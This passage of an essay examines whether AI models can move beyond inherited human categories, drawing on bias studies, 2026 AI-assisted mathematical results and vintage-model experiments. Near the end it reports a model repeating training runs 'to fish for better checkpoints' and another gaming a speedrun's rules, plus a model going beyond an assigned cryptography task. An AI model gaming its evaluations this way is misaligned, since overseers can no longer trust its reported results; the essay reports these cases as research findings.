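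To test the idea, they wrote a new version in April 2025 in which the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models they asked recommended swapping, and none considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. They also explained the original puzzle to people and then asked them the same question. They kept ten of the fourteen replies, and all ten mentioned that a goat might be worth more than a car.

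The contrast is striking, but the test is small. The question leaves out what the contestant wants, and the models' advice is right for anyone who still wants the car. Some of the people noticed the goat's value and then got the probabilities wrong. Collins also tried a version in which the goats defecate on their way to their places, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Probably nobody had published that puzzle, and Collins and Thorne admit that the success is hard to explain. Millière and Buckner describe a more controlled result, in which models trained only on sentences with adjacent subjects and verbs could still make them agree when many words separated them. Models can therefore apply what they have learned to cases that their training text did not contain.

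Collins and Thorne accept that better design and training also improve models, and their argument best explains one kind of error, which researchers call *overshadowing*. A model makes this error when so much text supports a standard answer that it gives that answer even though a detail in the question makes it wrong. One user told GPT-4o that somebody had put a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive when the box was opened. The model answered 50%, as though this were the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment, which starts with a live cat.

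Overshadowing could help explain the 2023 answers about kidney function, since doctors had published race-adjusted estimates for more than twenty years and the new equation was recent. But sometimes the correction is more common in the text than the error. When Collins and Thorne asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism, all of them answered no, and most mentioned the discredited 1998 study that had started the scare. People had written so much against the study that its refutation had become the standard answer.

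If this account is right, models will be slow to adopt a good new category and slow to drop a bad one, because at first there is more old writing than new. This resembles the conservatism objection to Goodman, except that the volume of text replaces the number of projections. Researchers can look for the effect in vintage models, language models trained only on text written before a chosen date.

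### Whether later training can remove the mistakes

Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that no amount of later training will solve the problem. He starts from a definition of bias that would cover the dead cat:

bias = 1 / D(P(answer | question) ‖ P(answer))

Here P(answer) gives the probabilities of a model's answers before it has the question, P(answer | question) gives them afterwards, and D measures how much the two differ. A model that answers "50%" to every question has a D of zero and therefore infinite bias. Resnik does not think all bias is bad, since every learner needs some prior expectations. Bias becomes harmful when a model relies on information it should not use.

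He argues that next-word training cannot separate harmful expectations from useful ones. He gives three statements about nurses in the United States: they are healthcare workers, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what "nurse" means. The other two happen to be true now, but it would be wrong to use the one about dresses to guess which guest at a party is the nurse. In training text, all three appear only as words that tend to occur together.

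The usual remedy is to have people rate a model's answers and then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Resnik objects that this replaces the biases of many writers with those of a few raters, and that social norms change faster than developers can collect ratings. The procedure also penalises large departures from the pretrained model, because without that limit it can start to produce gibberish. Resnik compares the result to squeezing a balloon, which pushes the problem somewhere else. He cites a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, in which models that described African Americans favourably when asked directly still showed prejudice against text in African American dialect.

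The weakest step is the claim that training text does not mark these differences. People also write that many nurses are men, that it is rude to assume otherwise, and that jade is two minerals. A model must learn such distinctions to predict those passages well. Resnik replies that a model may state a distinction when asked but fail to apply it elsewhere. He admits that he has no proof that models fail to learn it, and that his conclusion might not hold for models trained on carefully selected text or on more than text. His dress example also differs from a bad kind because the generalisation is true and only some uses of it are wrong. A false generalisation about kidneys should be easier to correct, since measurements count against it.

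A fair test therefore has to examine what models do when nobody mentions race. Hofmann and colleagues tested models' responses to dialect and found prejudice. Young and Matthews left out the patient's race, gave only a name, such as Greg or Jamal, and found no reliable difference in treatment. They had expected names to reveal a bias that explicit labels would hide. But they also cite hiring studies in which names did affect models' recommendations. Later training, better text or both appear to have removed some inherited biases, but others remain in other tasks.

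GPT-2 and GPT-3 came before the post-training developers now use, so their results on Q-Pain suggest what models absorb from text alone. The improvement since then fits the view that later training corrects such errors, but newer models also differ in size and training data, and comparing finished models can't separate these causes. Resnik himself mentions an experiment in which a little extra training on malicious code led models to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. He takes it as a warning about side effects, but it also shows that later training can change a model's behaviour far beyond the examples it contains, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining fixes the outcome.

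People had already found all the mistakes in these studies. Doctors had measured skin and revised the kidney equation, so there was a correction for models to learn and for raters to enforce. When people still trust a bad category, there is no correction to learn, and raters would probably mark the mistaken answer as correct. A model could then avoid the mistake only by finding out for itself that the category's members are not alike. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum described a learner that could do this.

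## Do inherited categories hold AI back in science? The two cases

Pessimists think inherited categories do the most damage at the frontier of a science, where nobody has yet written the correction that a model would need to learn. They argue that a system trained on existing text and data will keep refining its predictions in the existing vocabulary. Optimists reply that human scientists inherit their vocabulary too, and that AI models refuted three well-known mathematical conjectures between May and October 2026. Both sides could be right, since a model might reach surprising results without forming a new concept.

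### A theory with almost no errors to learn from

In *LLMs can't jump*, the Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) makes the most detailed pessimistic case. He follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in dividing reasoning into deduction (applying a rule to a case), induction (drawing a rule from many cases) and *abduction* (inventing an explanation for something surprising). He grants that language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but he denies that they can make the kind of abductive "jump" that led Albert Einstein to general relativity.

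Newton's theory of gravity had almost nothing visibly wrong with it when Einstein replaced it. Experiments had confirmed one of its basic assumptions, that a body's weight is proportional to its inertia, to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun moves round by 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory predicts, or less than a ten-millionth of a circle per orbit. Astronomers suspected that an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury.

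A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would therefore have had little to reduce, and Zahavy argues that nothing would have pushed it towards a new account of space and time. It could also have removed the remaining error with a small change to Newton's law of gravity. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall showed that changing the law's exponent from 2 to 2.00000016 would account for Mercury's orbit. Later work on the Moon's orbit ruled this out, but at the time it fixed the anomaly and kept all of Newton's concepts. Zahavy expects that an AI looking for the shortest description of its data would choose such a patch, because curved space complicates a theory before simplifying it.

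Einstein's route to general relativity began in 1907, when he imagined a man falling from a roof and realised that the man would not feel his weight. He concluded that an observer in a closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. Zahavy thinks this insight depended on imagined physical sensation, which text can't supply, and he suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act and observe the results. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that models can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms. But he thinks they cannot invent a cause that nobody has yet described in words.

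Fitting the observations was not enough to produce general relativity. But Einstein had the same observations as everyone else, so this history counts against AI only if fitting observations is all that AI can do. Language models also learn from arguments. A model trained on the literature up to 1907 could have read Ernst Mach's criticism of Newton's absolute space, and it could have noticed that Newton's gravity acts instantly while special relativity lets no signal travel faster than light. Zahavy agrees that a model could find a contradiction like this in the literature, and he thinks a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. His claim therefore concerns only the choice of new starting assumptions, which is narrower than his title suggests. He supports it with one historical case and no experiment.

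### Records kept under old headings

In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, an essay for Asimov Press, Djajadikerta calls what the pessimists fear *hypernormal science*, a play on Kuhn's "normal science". In this state, scientists keep getting better at predicting within their current models while becoming less able to ask new kinds of question.

One of his examples is cholera. During the London epidemic of 1849, the physician William Farr found that death rates fell steadily with height above the Thames. He believed that foul air caused the disease and collected in low places. An AI trained on his tables could have predicted which districts would suffer most in the next outbreak. But it could not have come up with the idea of a microbe carried in water, because nobody had recorded anything like that. Scorzato makes the same point about what past theories led people to measure.

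Another London physician, John Snow, had argued in an 1849 pamphlet that cholera spread through water. In 1854 he studied an area where two water companies had laid pipes along the same streets, and found out which company supplied each house. The company that drew its water from a sewage-polluted stretch of the river had 315 deaths per 10,000 houses, and the other had 37. Height could not explain the difference between next-door neighbours. Better analysis of Farr's tables would not have revealed this, because they did not record which company supplied each house. This suggests a remedy, since a model limited to existing data could not have added that information, but one that could read Snow's pamphlet and request new measurements might have.

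Djajadikerta also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the planets' orbits accurately, but it used a patchwork of regularities rather than anything that corresponded to gravity. So a system can predict well without acquiring the concept a physicist would use to explain its success. However, this model was trained only on orbits, not on physics books.

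His argument comes closest to the conservatism objection when he discusses "AI scientists", systems that propose ideas, test them and write up the results. Such a system must decide which ideas to pursue, and usually the only standard it has is how well an idea fits existing science, for example in a simulated peer review. A good new category would tend to do badly on that standard, much as "mammal" ranks below "fish" under Goodman's rule.

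Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who study management and strategy, make a related argument in "Theory Is All You Need" (2024). They consider AI prediction backward-looking because it depends on what people have already written, whereas a person can act on a belief that most of the evidence so far seems to contradict. They expect that a language model trained on everything written by 1633 would have rejected Galileo's claim that the Earth moves, because the great majority of texts said it stood still. Their other main example is the Wright brothers, who kept working on powered flight when many experts thought it was impossible or far off. The brothers divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments on each.

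But a model learns more than which claims appear in the most texts. To predict Galileo's writing, the model of 1633 would have had to learn his arguments as well as his opponents' objections, just as a model has to learn the difference between nephrite and jadeite to predict a mineralogist's sentences. It would probably have been able to state the case for a moving Earth. It is less clear whether it would have judged that case the better one, and the reply does not answer that part of Felin and Holweg's argument.

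### Whether AI use narrows research

Some statistical evidence also supports the pessimists. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Qianyue Hao and colleagues examined about 41 million research papers in the natural sciences. They used a language model to identify the papers that relied on AI, then compared those papers and their authors with the rest. Djajadikerta reports that scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but AI-assisted research as a whole covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. He thinks this is because AI draws people to problems that already have a lot of data, where the current framework is usually best established.

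The study is observational, so it can't easily separate the effects of AI from the choices of the researchers who adopted it. Those in crowded, data-rich fields may have had more use for it. The papers also go back to 1980, and "AI" includes decades of older machine learning as well as recent language models. A program that sorts galaxies by shape gets its categories from the astronomers who labelled its examples, not from a general body of human writing.

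A field can also concentrate on fewer problems and still develop new categories, as chemists did when they crowded into research on gases in the late eighteenth century. The study therefore supports the worry that AI will concentrate scientists' attention, but it is much weaker evidence on whether models can move beyond the categories they inherit.

### Why inheriting a category need not mean keeping it

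Human scientists also begin with other people's categories. Physicists trained in the 1880s learned about the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and many found it hard to give up. Djajadikerta notes that Henri Poincaré, perhaps the leading mathematician of the time, worked out much of the same mathematics as Einstein but would not discard the ether. Physics changed anyway, because other people were less attached to the idea. An inherited category can therefore slow down very able people without preventing their discipline from moving past it.

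A pessimist could answer that science depended on the differences between Poincaré and Einstein, and that a million copies of one model might all think like Poincaré. This is a reasonable concern about relying on a few models, but it applies to any set of shared habits, good or bad. Developers could reduce the problem by training models on different material or by rewarding some of them for unpopular hypotheses.

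The optimists' second point is that models also learn from the record of scientists correcting their categories, including histories of how they gave up the ether and Vermes. No student could read more than a small part of that record. A model might learn from it what a failing category tends to look like, for instance that its exceptions accumulate in one group of members. Histories alone cannot settle whether models apply that lesson to categories that people still trust.

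Developers also no longer train models on text alone. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. If a computer program checks the answers, it doesn't matter how familiar the terms in them are. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a valid proof about an object defined yesterday as readily as one about triangles. AlphaZero, a chess program, learned entirely by playing against itself and made strong moves that looked poor by human rules of thumb.

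Experiments can provide a similar check in the natural sciences. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot scientist that King and his colleagues built to study yeast genetics. Adam started with competing hypotheses, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran them with laboratory robots, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. In this way it discovered new facts about yeast.

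King is an optimist, but he thinks the old problem of how a machine can change its own language and invent concepts that its designers did not specify is still unsolved. Biologists gave Adam its vocabulary of genes and enzymes, and AlphaZero never had to test whether "bishop" was a good category. Experiments also give slower and less decisive feedback than chess games. As Djajadikerta points out, Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory at first explained the known results about equally well.

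### Three conjectures refuted in 2026

Mathematics avoids this difficulty, because a proof can settle a question without an experiment. It has also given the optimists their best evidence.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid with the right spacing has many such pairs. In a grid with spacing 1, a point well inside the grid has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 5² equals both 3² + 4² and 5² + 0². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns the distances of 5 into unit distances. By using distances with more and more such combinations, Erdős obtained slightly more than *n* pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, meaning that the number of pairs could grow no faster than *n*^(1+*e*), where *e* shrinks to zero as *n* increases.

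OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues then wrote a shorter version of the proof, with comments, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. They show that there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+*e*) pairs at unit distance, for a fixed *e*. Their explicit value of *e* is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed value above zero refutes the conjecture.

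The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with numbers from larger systems, called number fields, which include the roots of more complicated equations. Erdős had kept one number system and used more and more prime numbers, while the model kept the primes fixed and let the number systems grow without limit.

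Will Sawin, one of the nine, says people had probably missed this because the natural first step, trying a single larger number system, gives exactly the same bound as Erdős's grid, so there is no sign that the choice of system matters. The improvement appears only with a sequence of growing systems. This bears on Zahavy's argument because the model found the idea without a series of small gains to guide it.

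The model was also less committed than the experts to the expected answer. Timothy Gowers admits that it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Arul Shankar observes that the model spends most of its published reasoning looking for a counterexample. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that OpenAI released a rewritten summary of that reasoning, not the raw record. But the result itself shows that the model inherited the mathematicians' vocabulary without being held back by their habit of expecting Erdős to be right.

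The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. It says that if such a map can be reversed near every starting point, it can be reversed everywhere, so no two points can share a destination. On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, a map that sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Akhil Mathew had prompted the question and that Anthropic's Claude Fable had done work leading to the map.

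Terence Tao explained the example the next day on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). A map of this size would have to satisfy more than 1,300 equations, far more than it has coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. But the idea behind it uses school algebra. The cubic (*z* − 1)(*z* − 2)(*z* − 3) can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which root goes into the linear factor. Someone who sees only the cubic cannot tell which split produced it. If the coefficients of one split change very slightly, though, the roots hardly move, so it remains clear which root belongs to the linear factor. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one can therefore be undone near a known split, but not in general.

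The difficult part is restricting this multiplication so that the starting space is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao's account uses only old ideas. He shows by calculation that one restriction works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

The third result came in October. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and for decades nobody had found one with a smaller exponent. Computer scientists adopted the hypothesis that none exists and used it to predict that many other problems were hard too, by showing that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for 3SUM.

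*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with a method that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. For a million numbers this would save about 1% of the steps, but the method's enormous fixed overhead would cancel the saving in practice. The paper also refuted a similar hypothesis about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The central algorithm came from an internal Anthropic model. An employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on the difficulty of a related problem. Instead, without further human input, it found the algorithm that undermines them.

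People had used the well-entrenched category "at least as hard as 3SUM" to predict which problems had no fast solution. Some of those problems now have faster methods. Others, such as deciding whether any three of *n* points lie on a line, do not yet, but belonging to the category is no longer evidence that no faster method exists. In Goodman's terms, an old hypothesis keeps its power to override others until there is a counterexample, and the model supplied one.

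### New results or new concepts

Pessimists can agree with optimists on all of this and still say that the models answered old questions in old vocabulary. Thomas Wolf, whose blog post O'Reilly discusses, argues that language models only combine existing ideas, and that discoveries such as Copernicus's solar system or Einstein's relativity went far beyond that. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, came close to conceding the point about his own company's result when he told Scientific American that "the model did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

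Gowers suggests making this more exact by asking how many hints an expert would have needed to find the proof. For the unit distance problem he lists three: look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small. He thinks the full list would be fairly short, though it might include a few more. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem would have needed many more hints, because it brought in several surprising ideas from elsewhere. Melanie Matchett Wood similarly thinks the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had put in the time, but nobody had a reason to assemble them.

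A short list of hints is easier to write once the solution is known. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample himself and thought of using number systems of increasing size, but the approach seemed too hard to control and he made no progress. Shankar concludes that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". Smithsonian Magazine reports that Thomas Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems. The AI's result is a real contribution by the standard of ordinary research, even though it introduced no concept on the scale of curved spacetime, since most mathematicians never do so either.

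A useful test is whether a proof contains a definition that groups things in a new way, and whether other people then use it. Passing this test takes more than a new answer but less than a scientific revolution. The 3SUM proof contains a candidate for such a definition.

Suppose there are two groups of *N* people, and each person lists which of *D* films they have seen. Storing each group's lists in a matrix (a table of numbers) and multiplying the two matrices gives a table with *N*² entries. Each entry is the number of films seen by both people in a pair, with one person from each group. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the product *thin* when *D* is much smaller than *N*, and they call an entry *wanted* if it belongs to a chosen set of entries that one needs. The table compares three ways to find the wanted entries when there are *N*²/√*D* of them, ignoring constant and slowly growing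 factors.

| Method | Number of steps | If *D* is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Count each wanted pair separately | *N*²√*D* | 100*N*² |
| Multiply the matrices and get every pair | about *N*² | about *N*² |
| New algorithm | *N*²/*D*^0.063 | about 0.56*N*² |

The last row holds only if *N* is at least *D*¹⁸, or 10⁷² here, so nobody will run it on real lists. The result matters because 3SUM and the shortest-route problem both reduce to this task.

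The algorithm saves work by using the same products to compute many entries. Karingula and Lovett (2026) give the simplest description of this in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*. At each stage, every entry is the sum of six products from a shared pool, minus one product of its own. In their main theorem, each product in the pool serves at least 81 entries, so the pool needs only about seven products for every hundred entries. The algorithm then computes an entry's own product only if that entry is wanted.

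Other people began to rely on the new predicate within weeks, which justifies it if predicates earn their place through use by others. Karingula and Lovett's paper, dated 14 October, nine days after the original, renames the task "selected-entry matrix multiplication". *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (2026) gives the task a symbol and describes a faster algorithm for it as the key to the breakthrough. *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172 and lossless reductions* (2026) extends the result to larger values of *D*.

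It is less clear that the grouping is new, or that the model introduced it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams rewrote the proof before they published it, so the words "thin" and "wanted" may be theirs. When every number in the matrices is 0 or 1, as in the film example, computer scientists had also studied the task for years. They called it "offline set disjointness", which means finding which pairs of sets in a given list have nothing in common. By Goodman's rule, a new name for an old grouping shares the old name's record, as "sulphuric acid" did with "oil of vitriol".

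Researchers had classed the task among the most reliably hard problems in the field. Fast matrix multiplication seemed to help only with dense data, and this task requires only a sparse subset of the answers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other, better-known formulas and failed. The new algorithm showed that the task belongs with those that fast matrix multiplication can speed up. Alman and Vassilevska Williams say that the algorithm Anthropic gave them was essentially the one they published, so the model probably deserves the credit for this reclassification, regardless of who worded it.

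That is closer to moving whales from "fish" to "mammals" than to inventing "mammal". Both categories already existed, and the model found that one familiar problem was in the wrong one. Such a reclassification is more than a new answer. The naturalist of 1758 needed to make one, and Goodman's rule forbade it. But it is less than Zahavy asks for, and he limits his proposal to the physical sciences, although he thinks some kind of jump is necessary in every field. In all three mathematical cases, people had already stated the question exactly, and a proof or a calculation could show when a model had answered it. Einstein did not start with such a question, and part of his achievement was to find one about gravity that nobody using Newton's concepts had a reason to ask.

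## Experiments on whether models can leave inherited categories behind

Most tests of AI discovery are flawed because the model's training data already contains the answer. A current model shown the measurements that led to quantum theory will produce quantum theory, because thousands of textbooks explain it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that a modern model told to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably leave out what it learned later.

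Researchers have tried to avoid the flaw by training models only on old text, by making a model forget one idea, by asking for an invention newer than the model, and by changing what familiar words mean. A model might fail such a test because of its inherited categories, but it might also fail because it is too small, because its training text is scarce or badly scanned, or because it has no access to an experiment that human scientists needed.

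### A model that stops at 1900

Michael Hla's project *Machina Mirabilis* (2026) used a vintage model with 3.3 billion parameters, trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla gave it the observations behind quantum theory and relativity to see whether it would explain them in the old terms or in new ones.

One of these observations concerns the light inside a hot oven. Classical physics gives every vibration of that light the same average energy, *kT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant. In 1900 Max Planck assumed instead that light and matter exchange energy only in whole multiples of *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency and *h* is a new constant. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) describes this as an assumption with no place in classical mechanics. The average energy then becomes

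*hν* / (e^(*hν*/*kT*) − 1)

At 1,500 kelvin and a wavelength of one millimetre, the two formulas agree to within half a percent. At one micrometre, just beyond visible red, the classical formula gives a value about 1,500 times too high. Physicists had already measured this difference, which refuted the classical formula. Under Goodman's rule, a refuted hypothesis cannot override any other. Hla's test therefore mainly examines whether a model can invent a replacement, which is harder than giving up the old idea.

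Before any modern model had influenced it, Hla's model favoured classical terms, and further training on old physics texts strengthened that preference. This fits the conservatism objection, since a longer record of use made the old vocabulary harder to leave. But a model trained to predict text from the 1890s should predict classical terms, because physicists used them then. Most physicists also kept to classical ideas when they first saw these physics results.

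Hla then used reinforcement learning to reward good explanations of the puzzling observations, and the model began to show glimpses of the new ideas. The model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, reports a score of 0.58 on the project's physics test and describes a later version as the best. The card also shows that Hla chose the training step with the highest score, which tends to inflate the result.

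The more serious weakness is that a modern model did the judging, so its knowledge of quantum theory could influence the training through its scores. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of the answers mention light arriving in lumps. If the judge scores these answers higher, and each round of training multiplies their odds by 1.5, then 37% of the answers would mention lumps after ten rounds, even if the model had produced no new reason to believe in them.

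The idea that light comes in lumps was also old by 1900. Isaac Newton had thought light consisted of particles, and nineteenth-century books often discussed his theory in order to reject it. A better sign of discovery would be a claim Newton never made, such as the claim that each lump's energy is proportional to the light's frequency.

A failure would also have been hard to interpret, because a model that struggles with school science would probably not invent quantum theory, whatever categories it had inherited. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave Hla's base model multiple-choice questions from school science tests. It answered 37% of the easier set and 24% of the harder set correctly, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model of similar size, scored 77% and 52%.

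Part of the gap comes from wording. Luo and colleagues took a test of everyday knowledge, kept the questions about timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite them in older prose. Hla's model scored 36% on the rewritten questions, up from 32%, while Qwen3-4B fell from 66% to 54%. So a vintage model can look less capable than it is because people question it in modern English.

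### Talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger vintage model. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on web text.

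Their most original test uses computer programming, which did not exist in 1930. They showed vintage models of several sizes a few short Python programs and asked for new ones, giving each model 100 tries at each problem. The vintage models did far worse than modern ones, whose training text included code, but larger vintage models did slightly better than smaller ones. Every correct program the vintage models wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. For instance, when the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

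That modest success shows that a model can use a notation it has not seen before, but not that it can give up a category, because nothing in the text of 1930 conflicts with Python. The word "radioactive" was similar in 1898, since it did not conflict with an existing category either. A test of inherited categories needs a conflict like the one between "mammal" and "fish".

The modern twin differs from talkie in too many ways to be a clean comparison. Talkie did worse on standard tests, and leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 removed about half of the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that much of the rest comes from differences in subject matter and errors in the scanned text. In a separate experiment, they found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple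 automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. A gap between the twins could therefore come from transcription errors as easily as from old ideas.

Later facts also leaked into the training text. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws, and the larger one can give some facts about the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their own 1913 model to library catalogues that date a journal by its first volume. If a journal was founded before 1913, a later volume that mentions the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 could therefore enter the training text.

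Such leaks seem to be rare. When Luo and colleagues asked talkie about more than a thousand events after its cutoff, its answers showed real knowledge of at most 0.9% of them. But a vintage model that appears to discover a later theory could be recalling it from a single leaked article, so researchers need to search the model's training text for the theory.

Modern models also influenced talkie's style. Levine and colleagues used Claude to rate its answers during post-training, after which the 7-billion-parameter version wrote listicles. Luo and colleagues reduced this influence by building their model's training answers from words in pre-1913 documents, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Their model followed instructions about as well as Hla's, which was trained on answers that a modern model wrote without this restriction.

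Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at about the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, and thought they could collect enough old text for one comparable to the original ChatGPT. No tests of the larger model seem to have appeared. *Time Machine Experiments*, from September, still lists the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest models of its kind, and *Chronologic* (2026), from the same month, tested that version. Talkie's chat version scored 23 on questions of historical knowledge, against 94 for the modern model Kimi K3. Because it knows so much less about the past, its failures are poor evidence about the effect of old categories.

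### Making a model forget an algorithm

Researchers can try to remove an idea from an existing model instead of training a new one without it. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried this with 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They used three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

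The researchers removed one algorithm at a time. First they trained the model on examples of declining to answer questions about the algorithm. Then they let it write its own answers and rewarded those that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. Afterwards, on average, at least 90% of each model's answers to test questions revealed nothing about it. Finally they set a programming task with a time limit that only an efficient method could meet. The model could run code, submit a solution and, if it failed, get comments from a second copy of itself. It had 128 attempts at each of three levels of help.

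| Model | No hint | General idea given | Every step explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7% of attempts, 6 algorithms | 13%, 9 algorithms | 47%, 16 algorithms |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30%, 10 algorithms | 39%, 13 algorithms | 73%, 20 algorithms |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35%, 11 algorithms | 41%, 14 algorithms | 73%, 20 algorithms |

There were nine algorithms that no model recovered without hints. Most of them are hard, but the Boyer–Moore majority vote is very short. It finds the item that fills more than half of a list while remembering only one candidate and one count. A matching item raises the count, a different item lowers it, and whenever the count is zero the next item becomes the candidate. For the list A, B, A, C, A, the count goes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the method correctly ends with A. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote a working program every time it was given these steps in words and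 never without them, so it had the programming skill but lacked the idea.

Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 21% of attempts without comments, 30% with comments from the second copy, and 37% with comments from a stronger model. It recovered ten algorithms in all three cases.

Zhao and colleagues regard these rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent, because some knowledge of each algorithm probably survived. But the rates may not be an upper limit, because the procedure did more than remove knowledge. It also rewarded the models for not mentioning the algorithm, which may have taught them to avoid the idea even when it would help. The models' success with full instructions shows that they could still write the program, but not that they were as likely to come up with the algorithm as a model that had never encountered it.

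Zhao and colleagues also ran a simpler test that involved no forgetting. They blocked four models, two of them with about 30 billion parameters, from writing the words in an algorithm's name. The models could usually still reach the method, but less reliably. Their average success rate fell by 23 percentage points, while the number of model-algorithm pairs with at least one success fell only from 79 to 74 out of 80.

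This differs from Goodman's account, in which a new name shares the old name's record. In these models, some of the habit seems to be tied to the word itself. This is a dependence on familiar labels rather than an attachment to a mistaken category, since Dijkstra's algorithm is a good method for the task.

### An invention newer than the models

The research group Epoch AI chose an invention published after the models' training text ended, so it did not need to erase anything. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. They asked the models to invent a new way of training language models that would beat a strong existing one.

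*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced the human-invented method used for comparison. In ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems, each attempt receives a single score, which does not show which part of the program went wrong. This method lets the model also learn from written feedback, such as an error message, without a separate teacher model.

Neither AI model came close to matching the human method's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. It achieved 15% when compared at similar running times and without the improvements that Owen and Bye ruled out. The method also seems to have come from copying earlier ones. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones, and Fable 5 described its own repeats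 as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

The copying fits the view that models stay within what they have inherited, but results from two newer models suggest another cause. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper in training, but neither matched its result. Fable 5.1 tried the published method and abandoned it after several bad experiments. If a model cannot get a good idea to work even when it knows the idea, its failure to produce one is weak evidence about its categories.

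The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because Owen and Bye chose a human method that had succeeded, and nobody counted the methods that other researchers tried and abandoned in the same period. The sample is also small, since it includes only one invention.

Fable did better on a different task. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, reports an attempt to beat the human record for training a small image classifier. Fable introduced a new way of shrinking the images during training and cut the time from 1.98 seconds to 1.83, though it broke the rules in ways that people had to find and discount. Two-second training runs allow many experiments. Training a language model takes far longer, so the poor result in Epoch AI's test may be due as much to scarce feedback as to old habits of thought. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended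 AI research* names creativity and judgment as current limits, but also lists computing power and the need for real-world data as possible bottlenecks.

### Familiar words with new meanings

In another group of experiments, the prompt contradicts a model's well-established habit. These tests don't require historical text or missing experiments, because the prompt contains all the necessary information.

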